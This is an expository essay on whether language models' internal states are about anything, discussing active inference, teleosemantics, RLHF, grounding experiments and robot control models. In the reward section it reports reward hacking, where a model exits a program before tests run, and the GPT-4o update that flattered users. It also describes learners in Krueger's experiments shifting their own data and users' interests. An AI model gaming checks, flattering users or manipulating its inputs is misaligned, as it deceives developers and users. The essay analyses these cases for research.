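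Until recently, many researchers believed that training a language model on very small batches was unstable. Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, found that the trouble came largely from a setting in Adam, a common method for updating weights. Adam adjusts the step for each weight using a running average of its squared gradients:

v ← βv + (1 − β)g²

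With β at 0.95, the influence of a batch on this average halves after about 13.5 updates. In batches of 512 sequences of 2,048 tokens, that is some 14 million tokens of text. In batches of one sequence it is only about 28,000 tokens, so the average becomes very erratic. Marek and colleagues kept the half-life constant in tokens by changing β whenever they changed the batch size B:

β_new = β_old^(B_new / B_old)

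Reducing the batch from 512 sequences to one raises β from 0.95 to about 0.9999. With this correction, training was stable even with a single sequence per batch. Marek and colleagues trained a model with 1.3 billion weights on 10 billion tokens, which takes about 4.9 million updates at batch size one and 9,500 at batch size 512. Training on single-sequence batches produced a model that predicted new text better than one trained with standard settings and large batches. However, they had not tuned the large-batch settings for this model. When they tuned the step size for both batch sizes on a smaller model, the two performed equally well.

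Small batches still leave much of the hardware idle. At batch sizes of one and two, Marek and colleagues lost roughly 30–70% of their hardware efficiency, and they do not recommend such sizes for practical use. They note that training frontier models efficiently on large clusters can require batches of many millions of tokens. The updates must also run one after another, so 7.5 billion of them would take more than two years even at a hundredth of a second each.

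The regime Leventov described is infeasible for the largest models but quite feasible for small ones. Marek and colleagues compared how well their models predicted text but did not test them for curiosity. Runs of their 1.3-billion-weight model took about 100 hours on average on four chips, so it would be practical to train one model with small batches and another with large batches, then compare their answers to odd prompts. The similar losses are only a weak reason to expect similar answers, because odd prompts are too rare in ordinary text to affect the average loss much.

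### Flatter answers without curiosity

Leventov's prediction about random answers has a simpler explanation that works at any batch size. Varied answers to strange prompts may just result from good calibration, meaning that the model's probabilities match the actual frequencies. Suppose that four different continuations are equally common after a certain kind of strange prompt. A model that gives each of them a probability of 0.25 has an average loss of 1.39. If it gives 0.97 to one and 0.01 to each of the others, its average loss is 3.46. Pretraining therefore pushes the model to spread its probabilities when the text is hard to predict, and a feature that detects strange prompts would help it to be well calibrated.

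To show that a model is exploring, researchers would have to show that its answers are more varied than calibration requires. But pretraining penalizes that extra variety. If one of two continuations follows a prompt 90% of the time, a calibrated model has an average loss of about 0.33. A model that gives each continuation a probability of 0.5, in order to explore, has a loss of 0.69.

An explorer accepts a worse result like this because exploring brings better information later. A gambler, for example, can learn how often an unfamiliar slot machine pays only by trying it. A model in pretraining gets no such benefit, because the next batch is the same whatever it predicted. The training program also doesn't pick one answer and test it, so flattening the probabilities would not let the model discover anything.

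The same problem arises for clarifying questions. In a conversation, asking a user which blue thing she meant makes her next message easier to predict. But when a base model trains on a transcript, its question never reaches the user, so the question can't lower the loss by getting information from her, no matter how many batches the model trains on.

### Learners that shift their own data

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses a simple prediction task to study learners whose outputs affect their later data. In each round, a learner predicts two random numbers, y₁ and y₂. Both have an average of zero, so predicting 0 for each is best for the current round. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for y₂, y₁ will be exactly zero in the next round. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the learner's expected squared error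 on y₂, but it removes the variance of y₁ from the next round's error. If that variance exceeds 0.25, a learner that looked ahead would predict just above 0.5 for y₂, even though this increases its current error.

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would improve performance, and *hidden* if the learner would not learn that behaviour even with plenty of capacity and training. In their task the incentive to change the next round is present, but learners using ordinary gradient descent did not act on it and kept predicting zero, as the researchers intended.

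Adding population-based training, which runs several learners side by side, changed this. Every few updates, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth and slightly alters settings such as the step size. Learners that happened to make their own future data easier tended to perform better, so the procedure copied them. The learners then showed high levels of the unwanted behaviour, even though their performance was measured in the same way as before.

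A second task was a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always gives half a point more in the current round, but an agent that always defects averages −0.5 points a round, while one that always cooperates averages 0. The researchers trained the agents to maximise only the current reward. Agents trained by a simple form of reinforcement learning defected, as expected, but with population-based training they often cooperated, and they did so more when the copying was more frequent. Some agents trained with Q-learning also learned to cooperate without any copying, so training agents to maximise only the current reward does not guarantee that they will ignore the future under every learning algorithm.

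A language model in ordinary pretraining has no incentive to influence its later training data, because those data already exist. Krueger and colleagues say the same of training on independent examples from a fixed distribution. For Leventov's proposal to work, the model's outputs would have to affect its later data, and the training method would have to favour outputs because they have that effect. The experiments suggest that gradient descent alone may not meet the second condition even when the first is met.

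Krueger and colleagues built a toy news service in which recommendations changed what users were interested in. Recommenders with population-based training changed users' interests earlier, faster and further than those without it. Rotating learners between separate copies of the environment, so that none stayed to benefit from its own influence, prevented the effect in two simple tasks but did not work well in the news service.

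### Closing the loop

A year after his essay, Leventov gave the argument a different basis in a paper with Kulveit and others. They argue that language models already fit active inference except in one respect. The models' outputs act on the world, for instance when people post them online, follow the plans they contain or pass them to other software, and a few words of explanation may change how a reader thinks. But the models rarely learn from the effects of these actions. On this account, they lack a fast route from action to later training, and batch size is not the obstacle.

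Filan objected that the loop seems to be closed already, because each token a chatbot chooses becomes part of its input. Kulveit agreed that this closes the loop while the model is running, but compared it to a short-term memory that is never stored. Most of what the model has learned comes from pretraining, where the data didn't include the effects of its own outputs. He suspects it is hard to add a good understanding of cause and effect afterwards. He compared the model's situation to that of someone watching hundreds of security cameras in a building, who may find it hard to tell which figure is herself but will know at once if she waves her hand.

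Kulveit and colleagues list three ways of closing the loop, in order of increasing tightness:

1. People publish a model's outputs on the web, and developers train the next model on them.
2. Developers collect conversations with a model and use them to fine-tune later versions.
3. A model learns continuously, with its outputs and users' responses changing its weights as it works.

All three now exist in some form. The first happens in ordinary pretraining on recent web text. OpenAI and Anthropic both train on consumers' conversations unless they opt out. Continuous learning is the least developed, but in 2025 the code editor company Cursor reported that it was updating its autocomplete model several times a day, based on which suggestions programmers accepted. Autocomplete is a narrow product, and the model is trained using a score for each suggestion, not prediction alone. General chatbots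 normally keep the same weights between releases.

Kulveit and colleagues predict that as the loop tightens, models will become more like agents and learn to bring the world closer to their predictions, even if nobody intends this. Krueger's experiments are a reason for doubt. Let L be the loss, θ the weights and D the later data, which now depend partly on the weights because the model's outputs affect them. The full effect of a change in the weights on the later loss is

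dL/dθ = ∂L/∂θ + (∂L/∂D)(dD/dθ)

The term ∂L/∂θ accounts for how the model's parameters affect its predictions of the data it gets, and the rest of the formula accounts for how they affect the data itself. In ordinary pretraining the parameters don't affect the data, so dD/dθ is zero. If the model's outputs influence its later training data, dD/dθ is no longer zero, but a standard training program still treats the data as given and calculates only ∂L/∂θ. The model would then learn from data it had influenced, but it would not be trained to influence that data.

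The prediction could still come true if something else selected models by their effects. Developers try many versions of a model and build on the ones people like, which resembles population-based training with very long intervals between selections. Reinforcement learning on whole conversations could also reward a model for what its messages lead to. In both cases, selection for consequences would produce the predicted result, and the number of batches would matter little.

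### Can a line of models make plans?

Leventov also regards a series such as GPT-2, GPT-3 and ChatGPT as an agent. Developers shut down models that fail, as Microsoft did with its chatbot Tay, and build successors to the useful ones. In a follow-up post he argued that such a lineage can plan, although its individual models cannot plan from one conversation to the next. Planning requires a memory of past events, and the internet would serve as the lineage's memory because later models train on articles and discussions about earlier ones. A sufficiently advanced model could identify with this history and with forecasts about its future, such as that language models will transform the economy by 2030. It would repeat the forecast to users, some of them would act on it or post it online, and the next model would train on the results.

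One cycle might take a year, but Leventov pointed out that governments and research communities often take as long to respond. He also thought the process could work with models that have very little self-awareness.

There is some evidence that text about earlier models affects what later models write about themselves. Kulveit told Filan that models from other companies were often confused about their identity and tended to assume they were ChatGPT, as one would expect if they had learned about chatbots from the web. But these models identified with a competitor's lineage, which would make it hard for them to plan for the future of their own.

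A forecast that helps to bring about its own truth is part of a plan only if its expected effect helps explain why it was made. If a newspaper predicts that a bank will fail and readers rush to withdraw their savings, the bank may fail because of the article, even if the editor printed it for some other reason. Similarly, a model's confident forecasts about AI might influence later models trained on them. But a model trained on many such forecasts would repeat them even if no later model ever read its answers, so that effect would not explain its answers. In the 2022 essay, Leventov counts the developers' beliefs among the internal states of the lineage. By that definition the lineage obviously plans, but only because the developers do.

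Teleosemantics offers a better defense of part of the idea. Suppose people repost some of a model's phrases and ignore others. The reposted phrases will be more common in the next model's training text, so later models will use them partly because of their effect on earlier readers. Over several generations, this would be the kind of history that gives the beaver's slap its function. The function might only be to get people to repost the phrase, regardless of whether it is true. But if readers mainly repost answers that turn out to be correct, those answers survive because they match the facts, and it may be possible to argue that they have content.

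### Passive models and living bodies

Active inference researchers disagree about whether their theory covers language models. In *Generating meaning*, Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues argue that a living thing's model of the world differs in kind from the one a generative AI system learns passively. To survive, an organism has to predict and control how its actions affect what it senses. It constantly tests its best models by intervening in the world, which Pezzulo and colleagues consider essential to genuine understanding. The article's highlights, reproduced in MindBlog's *Comparing how generative AI and living organisms generate meaning suggests future direction* (2024), add that purposive interaction gives organisms "a sense of mattering" on which their later knowledge rests. The researchers suggest that future AI systems might learn by acting before they train passively, or instead of it.

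Kulveit and colleagues reply that the difference is mostly one of degree. They distinguish having a tangible body from being situated in the world, which means physically interacting with some part of it. Language models have no tangible body, but they are situated because their outputs change things.

Intervening is a good way to learn about causes. Someone who only notices that umbrellas and rain go together might wonder whether umbrellas bring rain, and could find out by opening one on a dry day. A model trained on text can learn the results of experiments it never performed, because people write down what happened when they tried things. It has much less evidence about the effects of its own outputs, at least until people begin to write about them.

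The point about mattering is harder to answer. A person whose body temperature drifts far from 37°C will die, whatever anyone else thinks. This standard of success doesn't come from a user or manufacturer, and the fuel gauge had no such standard. Kulveit accepts that pretraining gives a model no real equivalent of the expectations that evolution fixed in people, but he thinks later training may supply a partial one by fixing the model's expectation of what a helpful assistant would write. Filan answered that people can remove some of the effects of this training for under a hundred dollars, so those effects can hardly be as fundamental as the need to stay warm.

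However, survival may not be the standard that intentionality requires. A false belief can keep a man warm, for example if he wears a coat because he thinks it brings luck. Burge's objection to teleosemantics also applies here, because staying alive is a practical success and a belief can be false without doing any practical harm. Pezzulo and colleagues have identified something that animals have and base models lack, but it takes a further argument to show that a base model's states are about nothing.

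### Rocks and degrees of agency

Calling a language model an active inference agent may not mean much, because the theory applies to so many things. Leventov explains that in its classical form, an agent is any collection of variables that interacts with everything else only through another set of variables, its boundary. He accepts that this covers almost anything we would call a thing. A rock qualifies, for example, because heat and pressure reach its interior through its surface. Being an agent in this sense therefore does not show that a language model has purposes, let alone thoughts about anything.

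His reply is that agency comes in degrees. He follows the biologist Michael Levin, who holds that we should find out by experiment how much agency to attribute to a system, using whatever description lets us predict and control it most efficiently. The laws of motion already predict how a rock falls, so saying that it wants to reach the ground adds nothing, but a dog is much easier to predict if we say that it wants its dinner. This view is close to Dennett's intentional stance, and it leaves little use for the general definition of an agent. Whether a language model has purposes would depend on how it behaves, not on the boundary around its variables.

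Leventov suggested a way to measure one of these degrees. Researchers would look for a feature that represents the model itself and measure how strongly it is active, even when the prompt is about something else, such as how to bake an apple pie. He later proposed that the feature most consistently active across unrelated prompts be treated as the "self". As stated, this test would also pick out features that don't represent the model. If most of the prompts are in English, the most consistent feature might be one that detects English text. A chatbot also has to write in the style of an assistant in every answer, so it could have a permanently active "assistant" feature that only controls its tone. To show that a feature represents the model itself, researchers would have to alter it and check that the model's answers about its own abilities, history and situation changed accordingly.

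Kulveit sympathises with the search for something like a physics of agency, but he told Filan that trying to explain everything with the free energy principle may be too bold. Active inference could still be right about brains even if it is wrong about rocks. But it would then need a narrower account of which systems it covers, and Leventov could no longer assume that a network in training is one of them.

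## Models trained on feedback about their answers

Unlike pretraining, reinforcement learning selects for behavior based on its consequences. Several philosophers argue that feedback on a model's own answers gives its internal states a function that concerns the world and not only text. Teleosemantic theories require such a function for a state to have content.

### From a rating to a change in the weights

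Training on human ratings is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers choose prompts that include factual questions and morally sensitive requests, such as asking how to build a bomb. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and raters rank them by norms such as honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness.

During training the model writes far more answers than people could read, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. It gives each answer a score, r. Developers usually adjust it until the scores fit the raters' choices under the formula

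p(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

An answer that leads by two points should win about 88% of comparisons. The language model then answers more prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training program changes the language model's weights to increase

J = E[r(x, y)] − β KL[π(y | x) ‖ π₀(y | x)]

The first term is the average score of the model's answers y to prompts x. The second is a penalty for differing from the earlier model. The current and earlier models give each answer the probabilities π and π₀, and KL again measures the difference between them. The number β sets the weight of the penalty. Without it, the model might learn to produce odd text that the reward model overrates.

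Suppose that before this stage, a model asked for the capital of Australia answers "Sydney" 60% of the time and "Canberra" 40%. Raters prefer the true answer, so "Canberra" scores 1 and "Sydney" scores 0. J is highest when the new probability of each answer is the old one multiplied by e^(r/β), with the results rescaled to add up to 1. If β is 0.5, "Canberra" rises to 83%. If β is 0.1, which means a smaller penalty for drifting, it rises above 99.9%. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, adjusts the weights without a reward model to make preferred answers more probable than rejected ones.

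With mathematics and code, a program can do the scoring. The model might write eight solutions to a problem whose answer the developers know. A checker compares each final answer with the correct one and gives a score of 1 or 0. If two solutions are right, the average is 0.25, and a common method subtracts this from every score. The right solutions then count for +0.75 and the wrong ones for −0.25, so the update makes the tokens in the right solutions more probable and those in the wrong ones less probable. For code, the checker runs what the model wrote and scores it by whether it passes a set of tests. The objective is the same as before, although some developers leave out the penalty for drift, since bad answers are less likely to get high scores from a checker than from a reward model.

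### Five things called grounding

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask whether Harnad's worry about symbols also applies to language models. A network works with vectors, which are lists of numbers, and training places the vectors of related words near each other. But a number that relates only to other numbers seems no better off than a Chinese sign that leads only to other Chinese signs. Part of the difficulty in answering, they argue, is that researchers use the word "grounding" for five different things:

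- Referential grounding connects a representation with what it is about, as a map of Paris is connected with Paris.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects a concept with perceptions and movements, such as "football" with the sight of a pitch and the movement of kicking.
- Relational grounding connects a word with other words, such as "bachelor" with "unmarried".
- Communicative grounding is the work two speakers do to make sure they have understood each other, for instance by asking for a sentence again.
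- Epistemic grounding connects words with a store of facts, as in MYCIN, a program from the 1970s that consulted medical rules to diagnose blood infections.

Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that only referential grounding can solve the problem, because the other four kinds of grounding connect representations to other representations. A visual image of a pitch can help make "football" about football only if the image is already about the pitch, and MYCIN's stored rules must have a meaning of their own. Relations between words are not enough either, because endlessly many networks of concepts could be equally coherent, and coherence alone does not determine which one fits our world. A conceptual role theorist would reject this last step, at least for words like "justice", though it is hard to reject for "uranium" or "Canberra".

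The final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) sets two conditions for referential grounding. An internal state must have a suitable causal and informational relation to the thing it represents, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. Edge-detecting neurons in the visual cortex meet both conditions. Edges cause them to fire, and evolution kept them because they respond to edges, so a neuron that fires when there is no edge misrepresents what is there.

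Coelho Mollo and Millière think that a language model meets the first condition through the people who wrote its training text, just as most people can talk about enriched uranium without having been near any. The second condition is harder to meet, because success at predicting the next token doesn't depend on whether the text is true.

### What feedback could add

They argue that human feedback adds a task whose success depends on the facts. For example, a state in the network might carry the information that Canberra is Australia's capital. If weights that use this state lead to more true answers, feedback strengthens them. The state then remains in the network partly because it carries this information, so carrying it becomes the state's function. If training instead leaves a model with a state that represents Sydney as the capital, that state fails by a standard that comes from its own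 history rather than from whoever reads the answer.

A model doesn't have to be accurate for its states to be about something. Prey animals often react as if a predator were near when none is, because a false alarm does them much less harm than missing a real predator, and their alarm states are still about predators. A chatbot that often makes things up could likewise have states about the things it gets wrong. Some neurons represent edges without understanding them, and Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that a model with such states understands anything or has a mind.

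A base model's sentences are often true too, but on this account their truth is a side effect. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) contrasts this with feedback, which removes inappropriate answers because of what they mean, so the meaning of past answers helps explain how the model behaves now. *Are language models rational?* (2024) goes further, arguing that a base model might represent the world without believing anything, since none of its states has truth as its standard of correctness. It argues that rewarding truthful answers can give the model's states that standard, which can make them beliefs.

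The philosopher Patrick Butlin defended a related view in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. He argued that a system that only predicts words performs a purely linguistic task and so cannot represent the concrete things that words describe. He thought a chatbot was a better candidate because its tasks may concern the world outside language. If so, it could share the concepts of the people it talks to without perceiving anything, much as a patient can have the concept of arthritis while relying on doctors to define it. Grindrod reports that Butlin has since modified his position.

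### Base models again

Unlike Butlin in 2021, Coelho Mollo and Millière do not rule out that pretraining alone could be enough. In a 2025 revision of their paper, they argue that it sometimes is, and describe this claim as more controversial than the one about feedback. Many different sentences can describe the same situation, such as "The tank is empty", "we're out of petrol" and "it needs filling up". A network of limited size will therefore often predict text more efficiently if it first works out the situation and then the likely wording. Training then favours states that track the situation.

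Coelho Mollo and Millière's main example is Othello-GPT, in which training preserved an internal representation of the board because it helped to predict legal moves. They expect this only in limited domains, because most of what people write about lacks a game's fixed pieces and strict rules. They still called this part of the argument more tentative in a blog post published after the paper, also titled *The Vector Grounding Problem*.

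They also suggest that a prompt can set up a temporary task. If a prompt lists several colour words with their numerical codes, the colours determine whether the model's next answer is right or wrong. Some evidence suggests that networks adjust to such examples by a process that resembles training. But within one prompt, no state persists because it succeeded earlier, so the examples may specify the task without giving the model's states a history of performing it.

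The efficiency argument works best where facts determine what people write, and less well where mistakes are common. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* draws the stronger conclusion that the activations of pretrained models represent only statistics about which words occur together.

### A marginal procedure?

Grindrod finds it odd that fine-tuning, a relatively marginal procedure that had been available for some time, should decide whether a model has intentionality. People began to ask whether language models mean anything because the models had become so impressive, and he argues that pretraining made them so. GPT-3 surpassed the best earlier fine-tuned models on a range of language tasks before it had any fine-tuning. He is not claiming that a system needs a certain level of skill to have content.

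The description was fair when he wrote it. OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning for InstructGPT, its 2022 version of GPT-3 trained on human ratings, took less than 2% as much computation as pretraining. The share has since grown. DeepSeek said that the later training of V3.2, released in December 2025, cost more than 10% as much as pretraining. xAI said that it ran reinforcement learning for Grok 4, released in July 2025, at the scale of pretraining. Most leading developers do not publish the split between pretraining and later training, so outsiders cannot give a typical figure for 2026, but Coelho Mollo and Millière are right that fine-tuning has become much more central to what models can do.

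The amount of computation a training stage uses is also a poor measure of its importance. DeepSeek produced R1-Zero in January 2025 by training a base model on checkable answers alone. This training took roughly 4% as much computing time as pretraining, but it raised the model's score on a competition for strong American high-school mathematicians from about 16% to over 70%.

A version of Grindrod's objection still applies. On a teleosemantic theory, it matters why a state is in the network, and feedback may have little to do with that. A base model probably has a state for Canberra before any rater sees an answer. If feedback only makes the model more polite, it leaves that state in place without selecting it. Yang Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that base models solved at least as many problems as the versions trained by reinforcement learning, given enough attempts at each problem.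 This suggests that the training mostly made existing abilities more reliable. But NVIDIA researchers then found that much longer training enabled a model to solve some problems that its base model never solved.

Evolution often gives an old structure a new function. Feathers probably kept dinosaurs warm before they helped birds fly, and selection for flight then preserved and altered them. Feedback could similarly give an old state in a model a new function, if it acts on that state. Researchers could test this by comparing the model before and after feedback training. If the state for Canberra has more influence on the answer afterwards, and the change came from rewards for true answers, then feedback helped to select that state. On this account, content depends on how feedback affects particular states rather than on the size of the training procedure, so a chatbot may have content of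 this kind for geography but lack it for subjects that feedback never touched.

### Truth or approval

If the raters in the Canberra example had believed that Sydney was the capital, the same calculation would have raised "Sydney" from 60% to 92%. The training program uses only the raters' scores and doesn't check them against the facts. It rewards any answer that raters approve of, even a false one, and gives no reward for a true answer that they reject. So the function that training gives the model may be to say what people will approve of.

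The frog's case makes this problem worse for Coelho Mollo and Millière. Millikan holds that the frog's visual state means "food" because catching a dark speck helped the frog's ancestors only when the speck was food. But a chatbot gets the full reward for a convincing falsehood. All the rewarded answers have approval in common, so Millikan's reasoning seems to favour approval over truth.

The best reply is that an answer's truth can explain why raters approve of it. Raters who look up the capital of Australia approve of "Canberra" because it is the capital, so the truth also explains the reward. This reply works when raters can and do check the answer, but not when they judge an obscure medical claim by its confident tone. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their claim to domains where the training emphasised factual accuracy.

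OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 and withdrew it within days because the model flattered its users. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had been holding flattery in check. If users shown praise for a hopeless business plan give it a thumbs-up, training on that reward strongly favors an internal state that tracks what the user hopes to hear, and doesn't favor one that tracks the plan's quality.

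But the user's hopes are part of the world too. If feedback selects a state for tracking them, the state can be wrong about them, as when it indicates that the user wants praise but the user wants blunt criticism. On a teleosemantic theory, training that rewards flattery therefore changes what the model's states are about, but they are still about something. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* similarly argues that fine-tuning in general redirects a model's representations towards human beliefs. A model might also have some states that track the user's hopes and others that track the facts. If researchers found that an internal state still marked a user's claim as false while the model agreed with it, the model would be flattering the user despite representing the facts accurately.

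Using an automatic checker removes the influence of raters' opinions, but the reward can still differ from what developers want. Suppose a model must write a program that says whether a year is a leap year, and the program is tested on 2019, 2020, 2023 and 2024. The model could write the full rule. It could also write a program that accepts every year divisible by four, which passes all the tests but is wrong about 2100. Or it could make the program quit before the tests run, so that no test fails. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that a model in training had learned a trick of this last kind and used it in many of its tasks. If all three programs get full marks, training has selected for passing the tests, and for following the leap-year rule only as far as the tests require it. Adding 2100 to the tests would catch the second program, but for any finite set of tests, there is some wrong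 program that would pass them all.

However, raters do not decide whether code runs. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) argues that language models have access to the truth about the world only through the people who supply their text and ratings, and that these people can easily distort it. That is less true of a model trained on the results of running code. People write the tests and could write misleading ones, but a computer determines the result. If the model uses an internal state to predict that its program will work, that state can be wrong even if everyone who reads the program agrees with the prediction. Such training could give the model's states content about programs and computers, but it would do little to give content to words like "Canberra".

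### Being answerable for what one says

Tortoreto (2026), in *Dynamic Derived Intentionality in Large Language Models*, objects to the whole approach because feedback calibrates a model to norms that belong to someone else. The model is like a shopkeeper's scales. Adjusting them to a standard weight makes them accurate, but if they then give a false reading, the shopkeeper owes the customer an explanation. A person who says that Canberra is the capital of Australia also has to answer for what she says. Others can ask how she knows, and she has to give a reason or take the statement back. Philosophers call this practice of giving and asking for reasons the space of reasons. Tortoreto holds that original intentionality requires a place in it, and that language models have none.

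Tortoreto calls a model's intentionality derived but dynamic, because a model produces new text to suit each context, while a book's words stay the same. He thinks models lack original intentionality, but not because they are unconscious or made of the wrong material. He compares their states to people's implicit beliefs, which are also picked up from repeated experience, stored in a scattered form and hard to inspect. He thinks models differ in that they cannot be answerable for anything, as people can be for their implicit beliefs.

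Children also learn from other people's corrections what counts as a good reason, so the fact that a model's norms came from outside can't be what matters. The important difference must come later, when a child grows into someone whom others hold to her word and who holds herself to it. Chatbots give reasons and withdraw mistakes when users challenge them, which looks like the beginning of the same thing, but they also flatter users, which makes that evidence doubtful. A model that gives up "Canberra" as the capital of Australia as soon as the user insists on Sydney has responded to displeasure, not to a reason. Experimenters could check whether a model changes its answer when it gets new evidence and keeps it when the user merely repeats a claim. Passing this test would show that the model is sensitive to reasons, though Tortoreto could still deny that it has the standing of someone who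 owes reasons to others.

Answerability is very demanding as a general requirement for original intentionality. Frogs and newborn babies can't justify what they do, yet many philosophers think both have states that are about things. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that some of a model's states can represent and misrepresent without an interpreter, which could be true even if no model is answerable for what it says. Tortoreto's condition may be better understood as a requirement for making assertions, or for having the kind of beliefs adults have, than as a requirement for having states that are about something.

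He allows that the gap is due to design, not metaphysics. A system with a fundamentally different architecture could in principle occupy the space of reasons, but on his account, giving the present kind of model more feedback would not achieve this. One possible difference between chatbots and people is memory. A chatbot that admits a mistake in one conversation will often repeat it in the next because its weights have not changed, so nobody can hold it to the correction. But a person with severe memory loss may do the same, and we still expect her to give reasons for what she says while we are talking to her.

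## Models trained on images and robot control

A vision-language model takes both pictures and text as input, and its developers train it on large numbers of both. Its connection with dogs therefore doesn't depend entirely on what people wrote about them. Shanahan doubts that this connection is the right kind. Suppose a user gives the model a photo of a dog beside a kennel and it replies, "This is a picture of a dog". If most of the dogs in its training pictures were near kennels, the model may be responding to the kennel, in which case it would say the same about a kennel with no dog. Shanahan concludes that the model's words are merely correlated with what is in the picture, whereas people's words have a causal connection with the world they share.

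That contrast is too sharp, because the picture helps cause the reply. The narrower questions in the kennel example are whether the model's word is connected to dogs at all and how reliable that connection is. Leventov replied to Shanahan that the example only concerns reliability. People make the same kind of mistake, though much less often, and their words are still about dogs when they do. In Leventov's view, grounding comes in degrees. A text-only model has minimal grounding, a model trained on images has more, and a person with several senses has more still. More grounding makes references more accurate and keeps them accurate when conditions change, but reference itself has no degrees.

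Leventov is probably right about the word "dog", which has a public meaning whatever prompted the model to print it, but an internal state has no public meaning. Suppose a state becomes active when a kennel appears without a dog, and stays inactive when a dog appears without a kennel. On an informational theory, the state is about kennels. Fodor's test gives the same result, since the state would still respond to kennels if dogs had no effect on it. A state's connection to dogs can therefore be so unreliable that the state is about something else, so for internal states, the question of how reliable the connection is isn't fully separate from the question of what the state is about.

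### Painting out the object

An obvious way to test whether a network responds to a dog in a photograph, and not only to the kennel beside it, is to remove the dog and leave the kennel. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran a very similar test in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*. They trained small language networks from scratch on photographs and conversations about them. A separate network, trained on images alone, turned each patch of a photograph into a list of numbers, which the language network received along with the words. They then used an image generator to replace an object, such as a book, with something else while leaving its surroundings unchanged. The networks then assigned a lower probability to the word "book", which shows that they were responding partly to the object itself.

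They examined how such links form in a simpler experiment, using transcripts of adults talking with young children. The transcripts include notes on the scene, such as "takes book from mother". Each word had one token for the notes and an unrelated token for speech, so nothing in the input marked the two versions of "book" as the same word. The researchers measured the link with

G = average of log [p(word | matching scene) / p(word | other scene)]

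If "book" has a probability of 0.02 after a scene with a book and 0.005 after a scene with a toy, that pair contributes ln 4, or about 1.39, to G. G is zero if the scene makes no difference to the word's probability. For each of 100 nouns, the study compared the matching scene with 99 others in ten contexts.

G rose during training in transformers, the design behind most current language models, although the networks were trained only to predict the next token. It hardly rose in LSTMs, an older design that compresses all earlier input into a fixed-size state. Early in training, G was highest for words whose two tokens had often occurred close together. That relationship later weakened while G kept rising, so frequent pairing cannot explain the whole effect.

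Much of the link depended on a few attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one position in the text to another. In the middle layers, about seven heads carried information from "book" in the notes to the place just before "book" in the speech. Switching them off raised the average loss on the spoken word from 4.77 to 5.62, dividing its typical probability by about 2.3. Switching off the same number of other heads left the loss almost unchanged, at 4.76. In the networks trained on photographs, switching off the corresponding heads raised the loss from 7.69 to 8.96, while switching off other heads raised it to 8.11.

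These experiments answer Shanahan's worry about mere correlation, at least for small networks, because the researchers changed the cause and observed the effect. In the transcript experiment, however, the "scene" was only more text, and Wu and colleagues accept that it can be seen as a study of how symbols become linked to each other. The results with photographs are better evidence of a link between symbols and things. Wu and colleagues found many similar heads in LLaVA-1.5, a full-sized vision-language model, but had not yet tested them systematically by switching them off.

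### From camera to gripper

A vision-language-action model uses camera images and a written instruction to control a robot. X Square Robot (2026) released one called Wall-OSS-0.5. Its vision-language model processes the images and an instruction such as "Put the red block in the left bin", and a second component generates the movements.

*Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) describes how models of this type generate a movement. They start with random numbers and change them step by step into a short sequence of actions, guided by what the camera shows. To train such a model, developers take a recorded movement a and some random noise ε, and mix them in varying proportions:

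x = (1 − t)ε + ta

Here t runs from 0, for pure noise, to 1, for the recorded movement. The network takes x, t, the images and the instruction as input and learns to predict a − ε, the change from the noise to the movement. Suppose a demonstrator turned the robot's wrist by 30 degrees and the random starting value is −10 degrees. The correct prediction is 40 degrees, and adding a tenth of that, 4 degrees, ten times brings the value to 30. A real model does this for many joints and points in time at once. The robot carries out the movement, the camera supplies new images, and the process starts again.

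X Square Robot also converts recorded movements into tokens and trains the vision-language model to predict them, with the same kind of loss as for words. Training on movements therefore changes the weights that process images and instructions, not just those that control the arm. The company tested the model on 17 tasks with real robots, without training it further for any of them. It reports average scores for progress through a task of 50.0 on tasks the model had trained on and 53.6 on new ones, up from 26.1 and 24.2 at an early stage of training. Some of the better scores were 100 for sorting blocks, 86 for stacking rings and 82 for tightening a rope, which was one of the new tasks. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that its model enabled a robot to fold laundry although the company had no laundry data for that robot.

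Unlike the text-only learner, a robot like this has to connect "left" with the left side, or it will often put the block in the wrong bin. The kennel problem can still occur, because if the left bin was blue in every recording, the model may have learned to choose the blue bin. Swapping the bins would show whether it had.

Robots also make mistakes that don't depend on anyone's interpretation. If the gripper closes beside the block, a state that guided it there misrepresented the block's position. Teleosemantics can explain why that state should count as being about the block's position, since states that track the block help the network match the movements of a demonstrator who was reaching for it. But X Square Robot describes training on recorded data, as in pretraining on text, so whether the robot's own grip succeeds does not change the weights.

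### Searle's man inside the robot

In 1980, some critics of Searle's Chinese room suggested putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols would be connected to things. Philosophers call this the robot reply. Searle answered by imagining the man from the room inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the robot's arms, but he doesn't know this. The camera's signals are only more symbols to him, so he follows his rules as before and learns nothing about the world outside. Searle added that anyone who makes the robot reply already concedes that thinking is more than manipulating symbols.

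If the man ran Wall-OSS-0.5 by hand, he would receive lists of numbers for the patches of an image, do an immense amount of multiplication and pass on the results. He might notice that the token for "left" is associated with patches from certain columns of the image, but he could not tell which side of the robot those columns showed.

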